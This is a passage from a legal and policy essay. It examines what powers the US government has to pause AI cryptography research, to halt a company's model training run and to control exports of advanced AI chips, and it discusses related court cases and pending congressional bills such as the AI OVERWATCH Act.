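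The case for stopping the research is weaker, because defenders need to know which other systems are unsafe. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead, since there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

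The NSA is also considering rules that would go much further. According to Geo News, AI researchers might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might get the first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. That matters because the NSA has no general legal power to regulate private research. If a company refused, the government would need another legal authority to compel it.

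### Ordering a company to stop training

Suppose an American company is training a model in its own Texas data center, and officials conclude that the finished model could break widely used encryption or that nobody could reliably control it. The president tells the company to stop, and it refuses. No court has ruled on such an order, so any account of what would happen is an inference from statutes and older cases.

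A direct presidential order to pause under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) would probably fail, because training a model in Texas isn't an export. But BIS treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. If BIS required a license for the company's training methods, many of its engineers might have to leave the project until BIS approved them, although their American colleagues could continue. A company that depends heavily on foreign researchers might have to pause anyway, and it would have very little chance under ECRA to challenge the requirement in court.

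BIS's rules generally don't cover published information. The company could therefore escape some of these controls by publishing its methods, or even the finished model's weights, though that would be about the worst thing it could do if the model is dangerous.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is also a poor fit. A president could meet its requirement of a foreign threat by citing Chinese theft of the model, but the order would still have to concern property in which a foreigner has an interest. A president might block a Gulf fund from investing in the company or stop the company from serving customers abroad. Losing that money could hurt the company, but the chips in Texas would keep running.

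The DPA comes closest, although it is much better suited to making a company work than to making it stop. The government could place a rated order for the company's computing power and so leave less for training. If the Pentagon took 80,000 of the company's 100,000 chips, a run with 30 days left would need 150. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the government would pay:

*80,000 chips × 720 hours × $2 = about $115 million a month*

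The Pentagon can afford that. But a company that uses its chips only for its own models could object that it doesn't rent them out, and the Pentagon would need a real use for them. A judge who found that the chips were idle would have good reason to call the order a pretext.

The president's power to allocate facilities is broader. Under BIS's rules, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop making something or forbid it to use particular facilities. A loose precedent dates from 1942, when the War Production Board closed most American gold mines so that miners and equipment would move to mining metals the military needed. It acted under an allocation law with wording much like the DPA's. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation for the closure.

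The board closed the mines because it wanted the miners to work elsewhere, not because gold was dangerous. A president who needed the Texas chips or their electricity for a military project could make a similar argument, but one who only wanted to stop the run would be using a law about shortages to ban a product. The law's text is broad enough that the government might win, especially during a war, but the company would have the better reading of "allocation." This also assumes that Congress renews the DPA after December 11.

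A more obscure possibility is section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Government lawyers might argue that this covers data centers, since they depend on such communication. But training mostly happens inside the building, so cutting the company's internet connection would not necessarily stop a training run.

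If the president gave the order without relying on a statute, the company could ask for a temporary restraining order the same day and cite the steel seizure case. The government would reply that Congress has passed no law on stopping training runs, which leaves the president in Jackson's zone of twilight. That reply might persuade a judge who had just read alarming classified evidence. It would be much less persuasive if the company had recently criticized the president.

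### Secrecy orders and classification

The government can also keep discoveries secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the commissioner of patents order an applicant not to disclose an invention if a defense agency decides that disclosure would harm national security. An applicant who knowingly violates the order can go to prison for up to two years. The act covers inventions in patent applications, so a company can avoid it by keeping its method a trade secret. A secrecy order restricts disclosure but doesn't forbid further research.

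The NSA has tried to control cryptography research before. In 1978 it obtained secrecy orders against George Davida, a computer science professor in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and against a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within months. The agency then turned to persuasion, and in 1981 a committee of academics and government representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. Some did. The first look that the NSA reportedly wants now is similar, except that a few companies have most of the important findings.

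Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls, or had produced. The main exception is nuclear weapons data, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act even when a private person develops it independently. Neither rule normally covers a company's own discovery in mathematics.

Security clearances could change this. People who get clearances sign agreements to protect classified information, and the Supreme Court has enforced such an agreement against a former intelligence officer who published a book without permission. If a company's cryptographers worked in a small team under a government contract, officials could more easily claim that the results were produced for the government and that it may classify them. That would explain why, according to one of the Reuters sources, some foreign cryptographers fear losing access to their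 own work. A company that agrees to the clearances may therefore give the government a power it otherwise lacks.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask a company to do almost anything, including stop its research, but the Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not use threats to do what the First Amendment bars them from doing directly.

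Maria Vullo was New York's chief regulator of insurance companies. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, she urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to gun groups. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she also told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of their legal violations if they stopped doing business with such groups. The violations were real and she had the power to pursue them, but the Court held that she could not use that power to punish the NRA's speech. It considered how she had spoken, what authority she had, whether she mentioned bad consequences, and whether the companies took her words as a threat.

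If an official told Anthropic to withdraw a cryptography paper or lose its government contracts, the company would have a good claim under *Vullo*. Nobody has reported such a threat from the NSA. The agency doesn't license the companies' products, and Altman sounded pleased to leave the decision to the government. But a request can imply a threat without mentioning consequences, and all three companies knew what had happened to Anthropic in February. A court might consider that history, although it would need more than a general atmosphere of fear.

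*Vullo* would help much less with the training run in Texas. The decision protects speech, and an official who wants to stop a run because of what the model can do isn't obviously suppressing anyone's views. Even a strong claim may bring little money, because in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo, the official in that case, was immune from damages since the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

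Outsiders would have trouble suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue federal officials over the removal of their posts, because they couldn't show that government pressure had caused the removals and would do so again. A university cryptographer who wanted to read the unpublished findings would face the same problem. The companies might have kept those findings secret anyway, and they describe the restrictions in their joint statement as their own decision.

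### The fight over publishing encryption code

A binding rule on cryptography research would revive a dispute from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and discuss it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed an export license, because putting code on the internet lets foreigners read it. Bernstein sued in 1995.

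In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore considered the license requirement a prior restraint, a rule that lets the government stop speech before it happens. Courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, and these rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and barred judicial review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling computers, so regulating its export restricted speech no more than regulating the export of a machine would.

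The decision never became a binding precedent. The court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 before that happened. Another appeals court held that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open how much regulation the government could justify.

The reasoning in *Bernstein* works against BIS because ECRA still has the flaw that troubled the majority, which is that officials decide on licenses with almost no judicial review. If BIS required cryptographers to get a license before publishing a proof, they could bring a constitutional claim, which ECRA doesn't bar, and they would have a good chance of winning. The government's chances would improve if it restricted only working attack software or a few details for a short time. It could also point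 to a much more specific danger than in Bernstein's case, since Snuffle kept messages secret and these methods could expose them.

Training a model is further from speech than publishing a proof. A company could argue that stopping a training run is like taking away a newspaper's printing press, because a model can't produce text until it has been trained. But the government regulates many activities that eventually lead to speech, and a judge would probably consider running a data center that uses a city's worth of electricity to be conduct. A halt that applied to every model above a given level of danger would be fairly easy to defend under the First Amendment, but the lack of authorization from Congress would be a harder problem.

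### Whether a president should have an emergency brake

Some people think this gap in the law is dangerous. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have countries agree to prevent artificial superintelligence on the grounds that it would kill everyone. The draft relies on international action rather than a president acting alone, but the United States would still need a domestic law to make its own companies obey, and a treaty could take years.

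There is a case for giving the government legal power to order a pause in AI development even if that prediction is wrong. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the planes with an emergency order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down at once and hold the hearing afterwards. An AI company that discovers something alarming may well pause voluntarily, as three companies apparently did with cryptography. A legal power would let the government stop a company that doesn't, perhaps because it has spent billions of dollars on the training run and thinks a rival will finish first.

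The fear that officials would abuse a legal power to halt AI training is just as concrete. In August 2026 Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and used national security as a pretext. With that power, the same officials could have halted Anthropic's training while its competitors continued, and a few weeks' delay can matter a lot in this industry. They could also have offered to lift the halt if the company accepted the Pentagon's contract terms. A president who wanted money could bargain in the same way, as Trump did over chips. Soghoian's objection to the cryptography rules also applies here, because an American order to halt training wouldn't stop a Chinese company.

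Leaving the law as it is doesn't remove the danger of abuse. A president who wants to stop a training run can already try deemed export rules, a rated order, a supply chain risk designation or an informal request from the NSA. Those methods have few standards and, in some cases, almost no review. A statute could require officials to show a judge specific evidence about what the model can do and to apply the same test to every developer. It could also forbid officials to accept payments or unrelated concessions for lifting an order. Judges already review classified evidence about terrorist groups, so secrecy isn't a good reason to exclude them.

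A narrow power of this kind seems better than improvised pressure, but only if judges would examine the evidence. The D.C. Circuit's treatment of Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that they would. Congress could limit the damage from a bad order by making it expire after 30 days unless a judge approved an extension. Without that requirement, a president could renew the order every month, much as presidents have renewed the Iran emergency every year since 1979.

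## Bills that would let Congress block chip exports

Before 1983, Congress could cancel some executive decisions by a vote, without the president's approval. It had written this power, called a legislative veto, into nearly 200 laws. One of those laws let either house overrule a decision to spare someone from deportation. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country, and in 1975 the House reversed that decision without a debate or a recorded vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Chadha. It reasoned that the House had legislated by changing his legal rights, and that Congress can legislate only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

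A law that lets Congress "disapprove" a chip export gives it less power than the word suggests, because the president can veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each house, which at full attendance means 290 representatives and 67 senators. The sale could go ahead despite large majorities against it in both houses, as long as 146 representatives or 34 senators voted to uphold the veto.

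Congress could make chip sales easier to block by forbidding BIS to issue a license until a new law approves the sale. If Congress did nothing, the chips could not be exported. A majority of either house could stop the sale, and so could 41 senators if the usual rules on ending debate applied. *Chadha* permits this because the approval would be an ordinary law. H.R. 5022, which Representative Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025, would require a separate joint resolution for each shipment of advanced AI chips to China, according to Congress.wiki. It has narrow exceptions, such as for humanitarian uses and American embassies. Congress often fails to fund the government on time, so requiring it to pass a law for every shipment would be close to a ban.

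### Arms sales and Russia sanctions

Representative Brian Mast modeled his chip bill on the Arms Export Control Act. Since 1976, that act has required the government to notify Congress before a major arms sale, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies. Congress could originally block a sale without the president's signature, but after *Chadha* it switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, and none has blocked a sale.

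Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when President Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted against the sale 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the required two-thirds. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to skip congressional review of about $8 billion in arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate fell far short of overriding him.

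Reagan kept his sale but gave up the Stingers, so Congress can change a deal even when it can't block it. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks most of the useful oversight happens before the formal notice. The department typically shows the committees a proposed sale in confidence 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally holds off until they resolve the objection. But such a hold has no legal force, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms for Israel despite one.

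Congress wrote a stricter version of this review in 2017, when many members feared that Trump would lift sanctions on Russia. The House passed the law 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2. A president who wants to lift certain sanctions must first report to Congress and wait 30 days, or 60 in late summer. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, the sanctions stay in place for 12 more days, and for another 10 after a veto, so the president can't lift them just by waiting for the review period to end.

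The main test of this law came in December 2018, when the Treasury announced that it would lift sanctions on the Russian aluminum company Rusal and two related firms after the oligarch Oleg Deripaska agreed to reduce his stake. The House voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions, but only 57 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, three fewer than needed. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019 without Trump having to veto the resolution.

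### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in December 2025, the month Trump announced the H200 arrangement. As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require BIS to notify two committees 30 days before approving a license. BIS could then issue the license unless Congress had enacted a resolution prohibiting the sale. The committee's version of January 2026 and a text Mast filed in June 2026 contain the same rule. In March 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the bill would generally prohibit licenses unless Congress approved them by joint resolution.

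The introduced bill covers data center chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and some weaker ones that pack their performance into a small area or move data quickly. Nvidia's H20 scores below 4,800, but the bill would still cover it because it can exchange about 4,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, well above the limit of 1,400. The bill applies to buyers in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and to their companies' foreign subsidiaries. For each license, BIS would have to certify that it could verify and enforce a ban on helping the buyer's military or intelligence services, and that the sale wouldn't leave American customers short of chips. The president could not waive any of the bill's requirements.

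The bill would also cancel existing licenses for these buyers and require BIS to deny new ones until two weeks after the administration sends Congress a national strategy on chip exports.

Congress would have to enact the resolution within the 30 days, and a president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. Both houses would therefore need to pass the resolution within about two and a half weeks to leave any time for an override. A resolution enacted later would still be law, but BIS could have issued the license by then and the chips might already be in China. Mast could fix this by adding the extra days that the Russia sanctions law provides.

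The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a tougher version 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present. It kept the 30-day review for the H200 but banned sales of anything more powerful, including Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. It also banned any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that scores 4,800 or more, so that Nvidia couldn't design another chip like the H20 to fit just under the limits. Khawam notes that this ban has no waiver, while the arms law lets a president skip congressional review in an emergency.

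In June Mast filed a similar text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House defense bill. The amendment's section on resolutions omits the fast procedure that the introduced bill borrowed from the arms law, so Senate leaders could decline to schedule a vote and opponents could filibuster.

The Senate version gives Congress even less power. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren introduced S. 4456 in April 2026 with two other senators from each party. Under the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), BIS would send the committees its certifications and wait 30 days, but the section on licenses does not provide for a resolution. *Chadha* did not strike down this kind of "report and wait" rule. Congress would learn about a sale in time to object but would need to pass an ordinary bill to stop it.

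| Version | Could a resolution under the bill stop an H200 license? | More powerful chips |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875 as introduced, December 2025 | Yes, if enacted within 30 days | Same review as the H200 |
| House committee version, January 2026 | Yes, if enacted in time | Banned |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | No, BIS only has to notify and wait | Banned |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Yes, but without a fast procedure | Banned |
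| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | None in Banks's summary | Banned for 18 months |

The ban on the most powerful chips would probably restrain a president more than the review procedure would. Under the ban, BIS "shall deny" the licenses, a clear command of the kind that FedEx and Changji Esquel couldn't find in ECRA. If BIS licensed Blackwells for Alibaba anyway, an ultra vires claim would have a good chance of succeeding, although someone would still need standing to bring it. The certifications would be much harder to enforce, because the bill would add them to ECRA, and ECRA's exclusion from the APA would presumably cover them.

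None of these versions would have applied to the chips for G42, because the United Arab Emirates isn't on their lists. The House and Senate texts would also loosen the rules for exports to that country. An American cloud company that met certain security and ownership standards could ship chips to its own data centers in most countries without a license, so Microsoft might no longer need one for its Emirati sites. A member of Congress worried mainly about self-dealing would have reason to want a bill that covers the Gulf as well as China.

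### American buyers first

In September 2025, Banks and Warren had tried a different approach, offering the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 3714* (2025), would have made chip makers serve American customers before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Senate included it in the defense bill it passed 77 to 20 that October, but negotiators dropped it from the final law after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

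Banks was still promoting the proposal as S. 3150 in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). By then BIS had adopted part of the idea by requiring a supply certification in its H200 rule, but BIS can repeal that rule without congressional approval.

The GAIN AI Act would do little to stop a president who wants to allow chip exports. Once American demand was met, it wouldn't block a dangerous export, and a president could favor one Chinese buyer over another as easily as before.

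### Trackers, equipment and rented chips

Other bills concern smuggling and foreign access to chips, and would give the executive branch more power instead of less.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). An amendment to the House defense bill, filed in June and published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

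One proposed method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer:

*greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2*

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometers away, so it can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves less, since the network may be busy. Neither this method nor an inspector's visit can detect whether someone is renting the chip remotely.

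A bill from Senator Pete Ricketts would make the Commerce and State departments press allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to factories in adversary countries. If an ally didn't restrict these sales, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, whose machines print circuits onto chips.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend ECRA to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet. This would settle whether renting a chip's computing power can count as an export. BIS would decide how to use the new authority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

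Representative John Moolenaar backed a narrower bill that June with Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat. It would make American cloud companies verify their customers' identities to find out whether certain foreign entities were training AI models in American data centers, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The bill had no title or number at the time. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses much of the same problem, but a statute would still be useful because a later administration couldn't suspend it as easily as this one suspended the Affiliates Rule.

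### The defense bill

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Their sponsors' best chance of enacting them was through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version in July by only 216 to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

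That month Banks announced that the Senate's defense bill would include a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. His summary, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), says it extends Trump's policy, with an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and certifications for less advanced ones. That is a clever way to sell it to Trump, but it also means the Senate text would mostly write into law what BIS already does. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, also agreed to include the Cotton and Ricketts bills in a large package of amendments. The Senate later postponed the defense bill until after the November election.

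The Megaspeed affair helped the bills' sponsors. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that members of both parties called for tighter limits after Huang's return to Nvidia. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* raised the possibility of a veto-proof majority. The committee votes make that plausible, but the arms sales record suggests that members find it easier to vote for a bill in committee than to override a president of their own party.

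Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the defense bill whatever it contains, because Trump wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass as high as 65 percent. As an advocate, he has an interest in sounding hopeful, and the GAIN AI Act looked secure until the final negotiations.

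Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and earlier votes, including the House's 369 votes for the Remote Access Security Act, would not carry over. Trump could also block a bill that reaches him after about December 22 without vetoing it. If Congress adjourns for good before the end of the ten days he has to sign or veto the bill, he can leave it unsigned and Congress cannot override him.

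The new Congress may be more supportive of these bills. After Democratic gains in the November election, Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, was already referring to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren". As chair, she could call witnesses and put S. 4456 to a committee vote, which would help a lot in exposing bad decisions. But a new majority would help much less in overriding a veto. If Democrats held 51 Senate seats and all voted to override, they would still need 16 Republicans to reach two-thirds.

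### Whether Congress should take part in licensing

Supporters argue that chips for China's military are as dangerous as weapons and should get the same review. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed Mast's bill on those grounds. Notice to Congress would also expose some bad decisions that courts can't reach, because BIS would have to disclose the buyer, the quantity and all license conditions before the sale. The committees would see any payment BIS had demanded as a condition, but not necessarily a tariff collected under another law or an investment in a president's family business.

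Some opponents argue that the bill unconstitutionally intrudes on the president's control of foreign affairs. When a social media post called it an attack on presidential authority, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied, "Correct." But presidents control civilian exports mostly because Congress gave them that power. A president who ignored the ban would be defying Congress, which is when presidential power is weakest on Jackson's scale from the steel case.

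The practical objections are stronger. Nvidia could lose a customer who needs chips now if it had to wait 30 days, or possibly 60 in summer. The wait would have made little difference to the H200s BIS has approved so far, since most hadn't shipped months later. The paperwork may be a bigger problem. Arms sales generally need congressional review only above a certain value, starting at $14 million for major equipment, but H.R. 6875 has no minimum, so a license for one server would need the same certifications as a license for 100,000 chips. A threshold would solve this, as long as sellers couldn't avoid review by splitting a large order into small ones.

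Nvidia would lose much more from the ban on new chips, which Khawam estimates would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations arrive. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to leave chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. Supporters of the ban can reply that Nvidia could sell the same chips to American companies, which is true while demand exceeds supply but may not be in five years.

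The case for blocking sales depends heavily on whether they would slow China's own chip industry. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to give Huawei a protected market. Warren argues that selling to China is "bad in the short run and worse in the long run". H.R. 6875 would have the director of national intelligence assess whether China would cut back its own chip program if it could buy American chips. That is the right question, but the bill would freeze sales before anyone answered it. China's limits on H200 imports suggest that it intends to build its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips. That weakens Sacks's argument, but it also means that a ban would deny China less.

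Technology companies also object to tracking. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" would make foreigners distrust American products. The council has a point, since a Saudi buyer may not want a chip that reports its location to the U.S. government, though that buyer already depends on the same government for the license. Anthropic stayed out of this lobbying, according to an Axios report cited by Roll Call. Its chief executive has compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips.

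If Congress reviewed licenses, companies would lobby its members over individual sales. The fight over H.R. 6875 suggested what this might look like. In the days before the January committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill in similar posts, two of which contained the same typing error. Several of the influencers had ties to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has shown who paid for the posts, if anyone did, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed any connection. The committee approved the bill anyway. Companies already lobby the White House over chips, and Huang negotiated the H200 payment directly with Trump, but it would be harder to win over two committees quietly than one president.

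Technical limits written into a statute can also become outdated. Under the January version, BIS couldn't change the thresholds until two years after the administration submits its strategy, and would then have to consult Congress and get other departments' approval. The bill would ban a new chip scoring 5,000 even though the far more powerful H200 could still get a license. This would help stop Nvidia from designing around the limits, but it will be harder to justify each year as ordinary chips improve. Congress made a similar mistake in 1998 when, worried about technology reaching China, it put commercial satellites under the much stricter rules for weapons. It didn't give the president back the power to move them to other rules until January 2013, and in the meantime European manufacturers advertised satellites free of American parts.

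The 18-month limit in Banks's summary seems wiser than an indefinite ban because Congress would have to look at the chips again before extending the ban. However, a president who opposed the ban could veto the extension.

A future president might also need chips to bargain with. If China offered to release American prisoners or limit its nuclear arsenal in return for Blackwell chips, a ban without a waiver would block the deal until Congress passed a new law. A deal that important could probably wait for Congress, but China might doubt that Congress would pass the law. Khawam finds it hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran, and suggests extending the 30-day review to the most powerful chips instead of banning them. The review would have no emergency waiver, and informal talks beforehand would let a president quietly drop a sale that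 Congress disliked.

That would leave more room for diplomacy, but it relies on cooperation that this administration has often refused, and on resolutions that have never stopped an arms sale. For the most powerful chips, a temporary ban is probably safer. If a president has a good reason to sell them, Congress can vote for an exception, which would need a simple majority in the House and at most 60 votes in the Senate, rather than two thirds of both houses.
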